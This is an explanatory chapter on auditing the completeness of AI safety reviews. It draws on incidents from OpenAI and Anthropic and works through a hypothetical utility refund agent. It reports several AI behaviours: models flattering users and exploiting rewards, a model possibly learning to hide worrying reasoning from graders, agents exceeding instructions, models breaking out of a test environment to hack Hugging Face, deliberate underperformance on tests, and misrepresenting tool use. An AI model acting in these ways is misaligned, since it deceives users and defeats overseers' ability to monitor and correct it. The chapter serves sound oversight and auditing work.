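According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial by itself before the launch. The combined model did well in the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Reviewers had no such evidence about sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process did not include a test for it.

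Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good numbers and launched the model. But the trial with users was poor evidence about whether the testers were right. It measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to earn them, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on both the reward and the trial.

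An OpenAI model update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see the problem, so they changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

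Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to list known limitations even for small updates. The electricity company's clerk who said the agent "sounds as if it has paid when it hasn't" is in the same position as OpenAI's uneasy testers.

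### Rewards and graders in 2026

A year later OpenAI traced a less serious habit to another reward. ChatGPT had a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward meant to encourage it also gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The reward affected the rest of the model too, which would have been easy to miss because it applied only to that personality. In November 2025 staff found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not look alarming and the word kept spreading.

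OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, goblin mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality. Engineers also found creature words in the data for GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models had probably written. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to notice, but if a reward for sympathy taught an agent to hint at refunds, that habit could spread the same way and be much harder to spot.

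Graders have also received information they should not have had. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader scores that reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. The AI safety group Redwood Research describes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* how OpenAI accidentally showed this reasoning to graders while training several recent models. OpenAI found out only when it built a tool to scan its past training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this error went unnoticed for a long time and followed a smaller one of the same kind.

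OpenAI checked its affected models and found no substantial damage. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, but saw a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had taught the models to keep worrying thoughts out of their reasoning. The available tests could miss such an effect if those thoughts were rare to begin with, and outsiders can't tell whether the graders did any harm.

### Anthropic's serving faults, 2025

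Between August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers although the models had not changed. The cause was the serving software, which Anthropic runs on chips from three makers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company holds all three to strict standards of equivalence. To detect any loss of quality before a release, its engineers relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users.

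The checks were not sensitive enough because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes without lowering its scores, and the scores varied too much for a small drop to be noticeable. Anthropic was not continuously running quality evaluations on its live servers, where requests could be misrouted. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Three faults overlapped. From 5 August, the software sent some short requests to servers that engineers had set up for very long ones, and a routine change on 29 August sent many more there. On 25 August, a faulty setting began to make some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. In the same week, new code for choosing each word exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely word. Engineers had removed an old workaround that hid this bug, because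 they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic published these figures for the misrouted requests:

| Group | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Requests to the Sonnet 4 model, at first | About 0.8% |
| Requests to Sonnet 4, in the worst hour (31 August) | 16% |
| Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with at least one misrouted message | About 30% |
| Requests to Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, at the peak | 0.18% |
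| Requests through Google's cloud service | Under 0.0004% |

For the other two faults it named the affected models and dates but gave no shares.

An average score could hardly have revealed the fault at its initial rate. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that usually gets 90% right varies by about one point by chance. A customer is more likely to notice the fault. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 100 messages has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of having at least one misrouted. In practice the faults clustered, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

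Anthropic corrected the routing on its own service and began developing evaluations that could tell working software from broken software. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems, added a test for unexpected characters, and switched from a faulty shortcut for choosing words to an exact method.

### Claude Code's settings and prompt, 2026

The quality of Claude Code fell again in March and April 2026, though the underlying model was again sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model. One of these, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Anthropic had accepted a slight loss of quality in its tests, but users objected, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

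Code released on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn, so the agent repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by staff. Two unrelated internal changes made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

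Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version, because reviewers who use a special build are examining a different system.

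### Tests that were too short, July 2026

OpenAI built a research model to work unsupervised for very long periods and approved it for limited use by staff. Reviewers did not examine the approval tests themselves, which were designed for models that worked for shorter periods. They assumed that the results would hold over much longer runs and that safety controls needed to judge only one action at a time.

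That had been reasonable with earlier models, which usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, but the new model kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which the model posted its results on a public website, although the user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In other runs, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. The electricity company's agent would do the same if it divided a £600 claim into three permitted refunds.

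A rare failure is more likely to appear in a long run than in a short test. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps on average. A 20-step test has a 0.2% chance of including one, while a 5,000-step run has a chance of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. This rate is invented, and real rates may rise during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining their instructions on long runs.

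OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When engineers replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. A replay can't recreate the original conditions exactly, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh trial. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

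The electricity company's test conversations may also be too short. If testers stop after ten messages, they will never reach the point where the serving software cuts the oldest text, which may include the agent's instructions.

### The test environment as a component, July 2026

The day after it published those lessons, OpenAI announced that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The environment consisted of isolated computers, a shared service for installing software, the test tasks and whatever monitoring was switched on. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". Engineers had tested the isolation beforehand, but the models found weaknesses that nobody knew about.

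A test environment is easy to leave out of a review because people usually think of it as a place to collect evidence about a model. OpenAI had also switched off many safeguards, including those it had just built for long runs, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

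In late May, an internal team had seen a warning sign when an agent exchanged messages and reached the internet, which it should not have been able to do. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that warning was. Engineers repaired the affected service, and the evaluations resumed.

The tasks also contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems.

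According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It has isolated risky work more strictly and written clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI later adopted the gates between research, staff use and public release.

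In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual system prompt and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim may be too favourable, because engineers had improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

An ordinary company can make a smaller version of this mistake. The electricity company's testers connect the agent to a full copy of the billing system. If the copy is still linked to the bank, the tests could send real money to customers before anyone has approved anything.

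### Which records would have helped

The table judges whether a component list or an assumption register would probably have exposed each fault before it caused trouble.

| Fault | Component list | Assumption register |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's navigation units | No. Everyone knew about the units | Probably, if the entry gave Ariane 4's flight path as the condition for the evidence |
| GPT-4o's new reward | No. The team had added it deliberately | Probably. It would have shown that nobody had tested for flattery |
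| The reward behind the goblins | No | No. Nobody would have thought of making a claim about goblins |
| Graders that saw the models' reasoning | No | Yes, if someone had to prove that the graders could not see it |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | Possibly, with a separate row for routing | Possibly. The change of routing would have prompted a new test, but perhaps not a sensitive enough one |
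| The word-choice bug and Claude Code's forgetting | No | Probably not. The usual tests did not reveal them |
| Claude Code's length limit | No | Only with a broader set of evaluations |
| Approval tests that were too short | No | Yes. The evidence came from shorter runs than the intended use |
| The test environment at OpenAI | Yes, if the list covered test equipment | Yes. It would have shown that nobody was monitoring the evaluations |

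A component list helps little in these cases because the organisations already knew about most of the parts that failed. The clearest exception is the test environment, which is not part of the deployed system, so a team could list everything its customers will use and still omit it. The review's list should include anything the agent can reach during testing.

The most useful field in the register would have been the conditions under which the evidence holds. The condition that differed was the flight path for Ariane 5 and the length of the run for OpenAI's research model. But an entry only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's managers had heard their testers' doubts about GPT-4o and launched it anyway, and Ariane's engineers had analysed the velocity variable and believed it was safe. The "probably" in the table is also optimistic, because the perfect register entry is easy to write after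 a failure.

The organisations relied on people noticing odd behaviour in use to find the faults that neither record would have revealed. Users complained about Claude's answers, and OpenAI's employees kept seeing mentions of goblins in model output. A company can limit the harm from such faults by releasing a system to a few people first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

### Failures that nobody publishes

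These cases can't show how often unexamined parts fail, or which parts fail most. A failure enters the public record only if someone notices it and the organisation then discloses it. If *N* failures of some kind occur, people notice a share *d* of them and organisations publish a share *q* of those, then

published failures = *N* × *d* × *q*.

Suppose in one year companies have 10 serious faults in serving software and 40 in training data. Customers complain about bad service, so companies notice 80% of the serving faults, but they notice only 10% of the data faults. If they publish half of what they notice, there will be four reports on serving faults and two on data faults. A reader would conclude that serving faults are twice as common as data faults, when data faults are four times as common.

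This section can include only failures that someone detected and that became public. OpenAI discovered what its graders had seen only because it built a tool to check. Ariane 5 exploded in public, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own tests. Axios reports that in the weeks after that incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its 2025 account that it does not usually share so much technical detail.

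Even when a company discloses a failure, outsiders see only part of it. OpenAI invited outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident but asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training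 data and count how often similar incidents occurred.

It is also unclear how often unexamined components fail, because organisations seldom report that they skipped a component and nothing went wrong. Every AI case described in detail here comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may only mean that these two companies publish more about their mistakes than others do.

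## Checking whether a review was complete

An auditor who wrote none of the review has to check it before the finance director signs the approval, because the electricity company can't learn what its own reviewers missed from other companies' published failures. Seven checks are worth considering. The first takes less than an hour, and the last continues for months after release.

### Computing coverage

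Suppose the reviewers examined four of the agent's twelve components. Coverage is 4/12, or 33%. The auditor then weights each component from 1 to 5 by the harm its failure could do.

| Weight | Examined | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Base model | Refund tool |
| 4 | Output filter | None |
| 3 | Fine-tuning data, system prompt | Training grader, activity monitor |
| 2 | None | Retrieval index, input filter, serving software, logging and rollback, staff who take over |

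The four examined components carry 15 of the 36 points, so weighted coverage is 42%. Reviewers can also use the weights to plan the next day's work. Examining the refund tool would raise weighted coverage to 56%, while examining the retrieval index would raise it to only 47%.

Neither figure measures how well reviewers examined a component. The base model counts as examined even if reviewers tested it on requests to explain a bill but never on an argument about one. A stricter auditor would count only components whose most important claims are known properties in the assumption register. The base model would then no longer count, and weighted coverage would fall to 10/36, or 28%.

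The weights can mislead too. Doubling the refund tool's weight to 10 lowers the result from 42% to 37%, even though the amount of work done is the same, so someone should set the weights before the review starts. Unlisted components still do not count toward the percentage.

### Crossing components with hazards

Reviewers can examine a component and still overlook one of the ways it could hurt a customer. To find such gaps, the auditor makes a table with a row for each component and a column for each hazard. The textbook chapter *Safety* defines a hazard as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. The company can identify hazards from old complaints and from accident reports about similar systems.

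Each cell records whether the reviewers tested the component's role in that hazard, assumed there was no problem, or marked the combination "not applicable" (n/a). An empty cell means nobody considered the combination.

| Component | Pays money the company doesn't owe | Reveals another customer's details | Gives false information about a bill | Keeps a customer from reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
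| Base model | Assumed | Assumed | Tested | |
| Fine-tuning data | Tested | Tested | n/a | |
| Training grader | | n/a | Assumed | |
| System prompt | Tested | Assumed | Tested | Assumed |
| Retrieval index | n/a | n/a | Assumed | n/a |
| Refund tool | Assumed | n/a | | n/a |
| Input filter | Assumed | n/a | n/a | |
| Output filter | n/a | Tested | n/a | n/a |
| Activity monitor | Assumed | | n/a | n/a |
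| Serving software | | Assumed | Assumed | |
| Logging and rollback | n/a | | n/a | n/a |
| Staff who take over | Assumed | Assumed | | Assumed |

The reviewers tested 6 of the 48 combinations, made assumptions about 14, marked 17 as n/a and left 11 empty. Reading along a row, from a component to the harms it could cause, is a forward analysis, and reading down a column, from a harm to its causes, is a backward analysis. The last column contains no tests, so nobody knows whether a customer whose power is off can get through to a person. Coverage could not have revealed this gap because it is a count of components, not hazards.

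The auditor then checks each empty cell. The refund tool can produce false information if it reports a failed payment as successful. The logs contain whole conversations, including addresses, so anyone who can open them can read customers' details. Some empty cells will turn out to be harmless, and the auditor can fill those in with the reason.

A component can cause harm while working correctly, as the lane-keeping car that Smith and colleagues describe does, so the table has to cover that case too. For instance, the input filter might block a message full of swearing from a customer who was asking to speak to a person because her power was out.

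"Not applicable" answers need their own check. The reviewers decided that the fine-tuning data could not lead to false information about a bill, but the clerks in those calls quoted old prices, and the agent may have learned them. With only 17 answers, the auditor might as well check them all, which would take an afternoon. If three were wrong, a random sample of six would have about a 76% chance of including at least one. Any wrong answer in a sample is a reason to check the rest. Sampling is more useful to a company with hundreds of answers.

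The whole exercise takes a day or two. It can't reveal a hazard that has no column, and it checks the components one at a time.

### Choosing which interactions to examine

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to analysing AI systems part by part. Failure modes and effects analysis comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software faults are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and remain until somebody changes the design. Analysing parts separately also misses failures that emerge only from the whole system.

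Khlaaf concludes that this method and fault trees are unsuitable for AI, although the chapter *Safety* recommends both. The objection is strongest against assigning failure rates to software and multiplying them. It is weaker against a table that contains no rates and is used only to prompt questions, but Khlaaf is right that such a table misses interactions.

Twelve components make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Examining every pair at two hours each would take 132 hours, and there would still be 220 groups of three. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method explained in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), helps a team choose which combinations to examine.

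1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and for feedback. At the electricity company, the agent sends requests to the refund tool, which reports back. The activity monitor sends alerts to an engineer, who can suspend refunds.
3. For each command, the team asks when it would be unsafe.
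4. The team works out how each unsafe command could come about. Often the cause is that whoever gives the command has wrong or missing information about the process.

The third step uses four standard questions.

| When a command is unsafe | At the electricity company |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the situation calls for it | The agent promises a refund and never sends the request |
| Giving it causes harm | The agent requests £200 three times for one £600 claim |
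| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent requests a refund while staff are deciding on the same claim, and both pay |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | An engineer suspends refunds after an alert and lifts the suspension before anyone has found the cause |

Suppose the billing system pays a refund but is slow to confirm it. The agent receives no reply, treats the request as failed and sends it again, so the customer gets the money twice even though no component has broken. The company could prevent this by giving each claim a reference number and having the refund tool reject repeats.

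The diagram might connect only 15 of the 66 pairs, and perhaps six of those could lead to a wrong payment. The testers should begin with those six.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes another way to reduce the number of pairs. Developers group components into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs. They argue first that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. Four subsystems would make only six pairs, though somebody still has to examine what happens inside each subsystem.

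STPA would probably take the company several days, with engineers, finance staff and call-centre staff in the same room. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software that had not failed. However, they developed the method themselves, and finding more causes doesn't mean finding all of them. The diagram also contains only the arrows that somebody thought to draw. The refund tool and the activity monitor exchange no commands, so the team could easily miss a settings file that the two share.

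### Estimating what two reviews missed

An auditor can estimate the number of faults in a system by having two reviewers examine it without talking to each other, then checking how many faults both found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first reviewer reports 12 faults and the second reports 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 findings are half of 20. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ findings and *m* in common, the estimated total is

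*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Findings in common | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

If the reviewers compare notes before they report, the overlap grows and the review looks nearly complete.

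The estimate is also too low if both reviewers skip the same component. Suppose the refund tool has eight more faults, and both reviewers skip it because it is ordinary software. The true total is 28 but the estimate is still 20, so the auditor expects 4 undiscovered faults when there are 12. Colleagues with the same training and deadline are likely to skip the same things. The estimate applies only to components that both reviewers examined, so the auditor should first compare which components each reviewer opened.

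Software engineers have studied capture-recapture since the early 1990s as a way to decide whether a document or piece of code needs another inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared several versions of the method using data from real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. The paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

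El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) were more optimistic about pairs of inspectors. In their simulations, a close variant of the formula above led to better decisions than never inspecting again. A simulation can't include every way real colleagues think alike, so the auditor should treat the 4 as a minimum. If 4 is already too many to accept, the company should keep reviewing.

A second independent review costs as much as the first. The company could save money by repeating only the work on the refund tool, the base model and the output filter, but it would then have no estimate for the other nine components.

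### Planting known faults

An auditor who has faults planted in a system knows how many planted faults there are to find. A colleague could plant ten in a copy of the system and ask the reviewers to repeat part of their work on it. The colleague might raise the refund limit to £2,000, delete the rule against splitting a claim, send alerts to an unused inbox and put a real customer's letter in the retrieval index.

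If the reviewers find seven of the ten planted faults, they have found 70% of them. If they also find 14 real faults, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real faults in total. But ten is a small sample, so the reviewers' true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, which would put the number of real faults between 15 and 40. Afterwards the company must compare the release with its manifest of hashes to make sure that no planted fault reaches customers.

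In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted a problem that was harder to find. They trained a model to produce whatever the graders used in training would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. They first trained it on documents describing about fifty invented grader biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited biases that they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just how to exploit particular biases.

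Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages and read replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data and studied the model's internal workings, which the fourth team could not do, although its failure could also be due to skill or luck. The planted objective may have been easier to find than a natural one, since the training data contained documents about grader biases.

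Later studies had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent investigated the same model and found the objective in 13% of single attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors examined five models and couldn't reliably tell which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests, even with access to the models' internal workings. Training the models briefly on a correct answer restored the hidden skill, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which led to false alarms.

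With a hosted base model, the electricity company is in the same position as the team that failed, so it should not expect to learn what the supplier's training did just by talking to the model. But it has its own fine-tuning data, its training grader and the grader's scores, so the reviewers should have all three.

Planting ten faults in settings and documents takes perhaps two days, while training a model with a hidden objective is a research project. Either way, people can plant only faults they can imagine, so if reviewers find most of them, that is only weak evidence that the review would catch kinds of faults nobody in the company has thought of.

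### Attacking the safety case

A safety case combines the separate pieces of evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to deployment "in a given context", so its main claim has to state the context. At the electricity company, the claim might be: "The agent will wrongly pay out no more than £5,000 a month when account holders write in English about household bills."

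The author divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The auditor then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely requests a refund that the company doesn't owe | Call-centre staff argued with it over 200 old disputes | Fraudsters may use arguments that staff didn't think of |
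| The refund tool rejects any request above £200 | It rejected all 500 such requests in testing | The settings file in the test may differ from the one in the release |
| The refund tool rejects a second request for the same claim | None | Nobody has tried it |
| An engineer reads every alert within an hour | Engineers did so for two weeks | They knew about the trial, and the launch will bring more alerts |

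The author has to answer each defeater with more evidence, a narrower claim or an admission that the doubt remains. For example, comparing hashes would settle the doubt about the settings file.

The auditor should also ask whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main one. Here they would not, because the agent could pay £150 to each of a hundred customers who had no right to it, a total of £15,000, without breaking the limit or repeating a claim. If the refund tool capped what the agent pays without staff approval at £5,000 a month, wrong payments by the agent could not exceed that amount. The argument would then depend mainly on simple software that testers can check, and much less on the model.

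OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for frontier training make this kind of attack a formal step. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case, and OpenAI plans to pause the affected runs if a new problem undermines it.

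IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. The electricity company could apply the same rule to its training grader. If the grader turns out to have rewarded false answers, the company needs to know everything else the grader scored.

These guidelines describe what OpenAI is putting in place, and no results have been published yet. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

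Critics doubt that a convincing case is possible for the most capable models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to continue, and companies could carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Good scores on alignment tests may also mean only that the model learned in training to do well on them.

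Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, notes that it is hard to draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, the safety case leaves out some of the risks, and if it is too large, the person writing the safety case has to answer for risks that nobody in the company controls.

Westover and Cotra are concerned about models that might escape human control, and their objections are much weaker for an agent whose payments can be capped. Long's point applies directly to the electricity company, because a safety case that treats the call centre as outside the system will leave out staff who approve whatever the agent recommends. The warning about a stamp of approval is also relevant, because a polished argument can reassure a finance director who hasn't read the defeaters.

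Writing the case and answering a dissent report might take two or three weeks. This process can't reveal a risk outside the boundary or a defeater that neither the author nor the dissenter thought of.

### Comparing forecasts with behaviour after release

If reviewers write down how often they expect each kind of failure, the company can compare their forecast with what happens. Most reviews end without a prediction that could be checked this way.

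*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting how a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a new one. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count instances of the known kinds. After release, the same graders count those instances again in real conversations.

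OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of simulated deployment using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about the use of a tool. Across several models, the paper reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

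The comparison with simpler methods is less clear-cut.

| Question | Deployment simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Did it predict whether a rate would rise or fall, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times? | 12 of 13 correct | 7 of 13, using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before |
| For GPT-5.4, how often was its forecast closer than the previous model's rate? | 11 of 20 kinds | The previous rate was closer for the other 9 |
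| And where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times? | 8 of 11 kinds | The previous rate was closer for the other 3 |

Averaged over all 20 kinds, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful in the cases where something did change, which matter most in a review, but reviewers don't know beforehand which cases those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

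The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model's release. The test is therefore less strict than one using forecasts published before launch. The AI graders are another weakness, because the same graders count misbehaviour before and after release. A kind of deception that they can't recognise will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will still look accurate.

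Simulation helps with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

An agent that uses tools is harder to simulate because a replayed conversation must not send real money. Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI employees' coding work with another model imitating the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to other services. An AI judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked these aids. The electricity company has a full copy of its billing system for this purpose, and should make the copy respond slowly or fail as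 often as the real one does.

The company has no earlier agent, but it can replay the conversations from its staff trial. If the reviewers forecast three wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations, the company should expect six in the first 2,000 after launch. If that forecast is right and the errors are independent, the chance of nine or more is about 15%, so nine would be weak evidence against the forecast. The chance of fifteen or more is about 0.1%, so if there are fifteen, the company should suspend automatic refunds and find out which component the reviewers misjudged. It can then turn each failure into a new test, as OpenAI did after staff used its long-running model.

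OpenAI describes the cost as a one-time investment in software, after which it can reuse the conversations and graders. The electricity company would need less software but more labour, because someone would have to compare a sample of conversations with the billing records every month.

Unlike coverage, a forecast can reveal a component that nobody listed, because the component's effects appear in the count of wrong refunds. Rare failures are still likely to be missed. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

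Old conversations also can't show how customers will behave once they learn what the agent can do. A refund scam that spreads in the agent's third month would be missing from every replay, and the company would first see it in the monthly count, after paying some of the claims.
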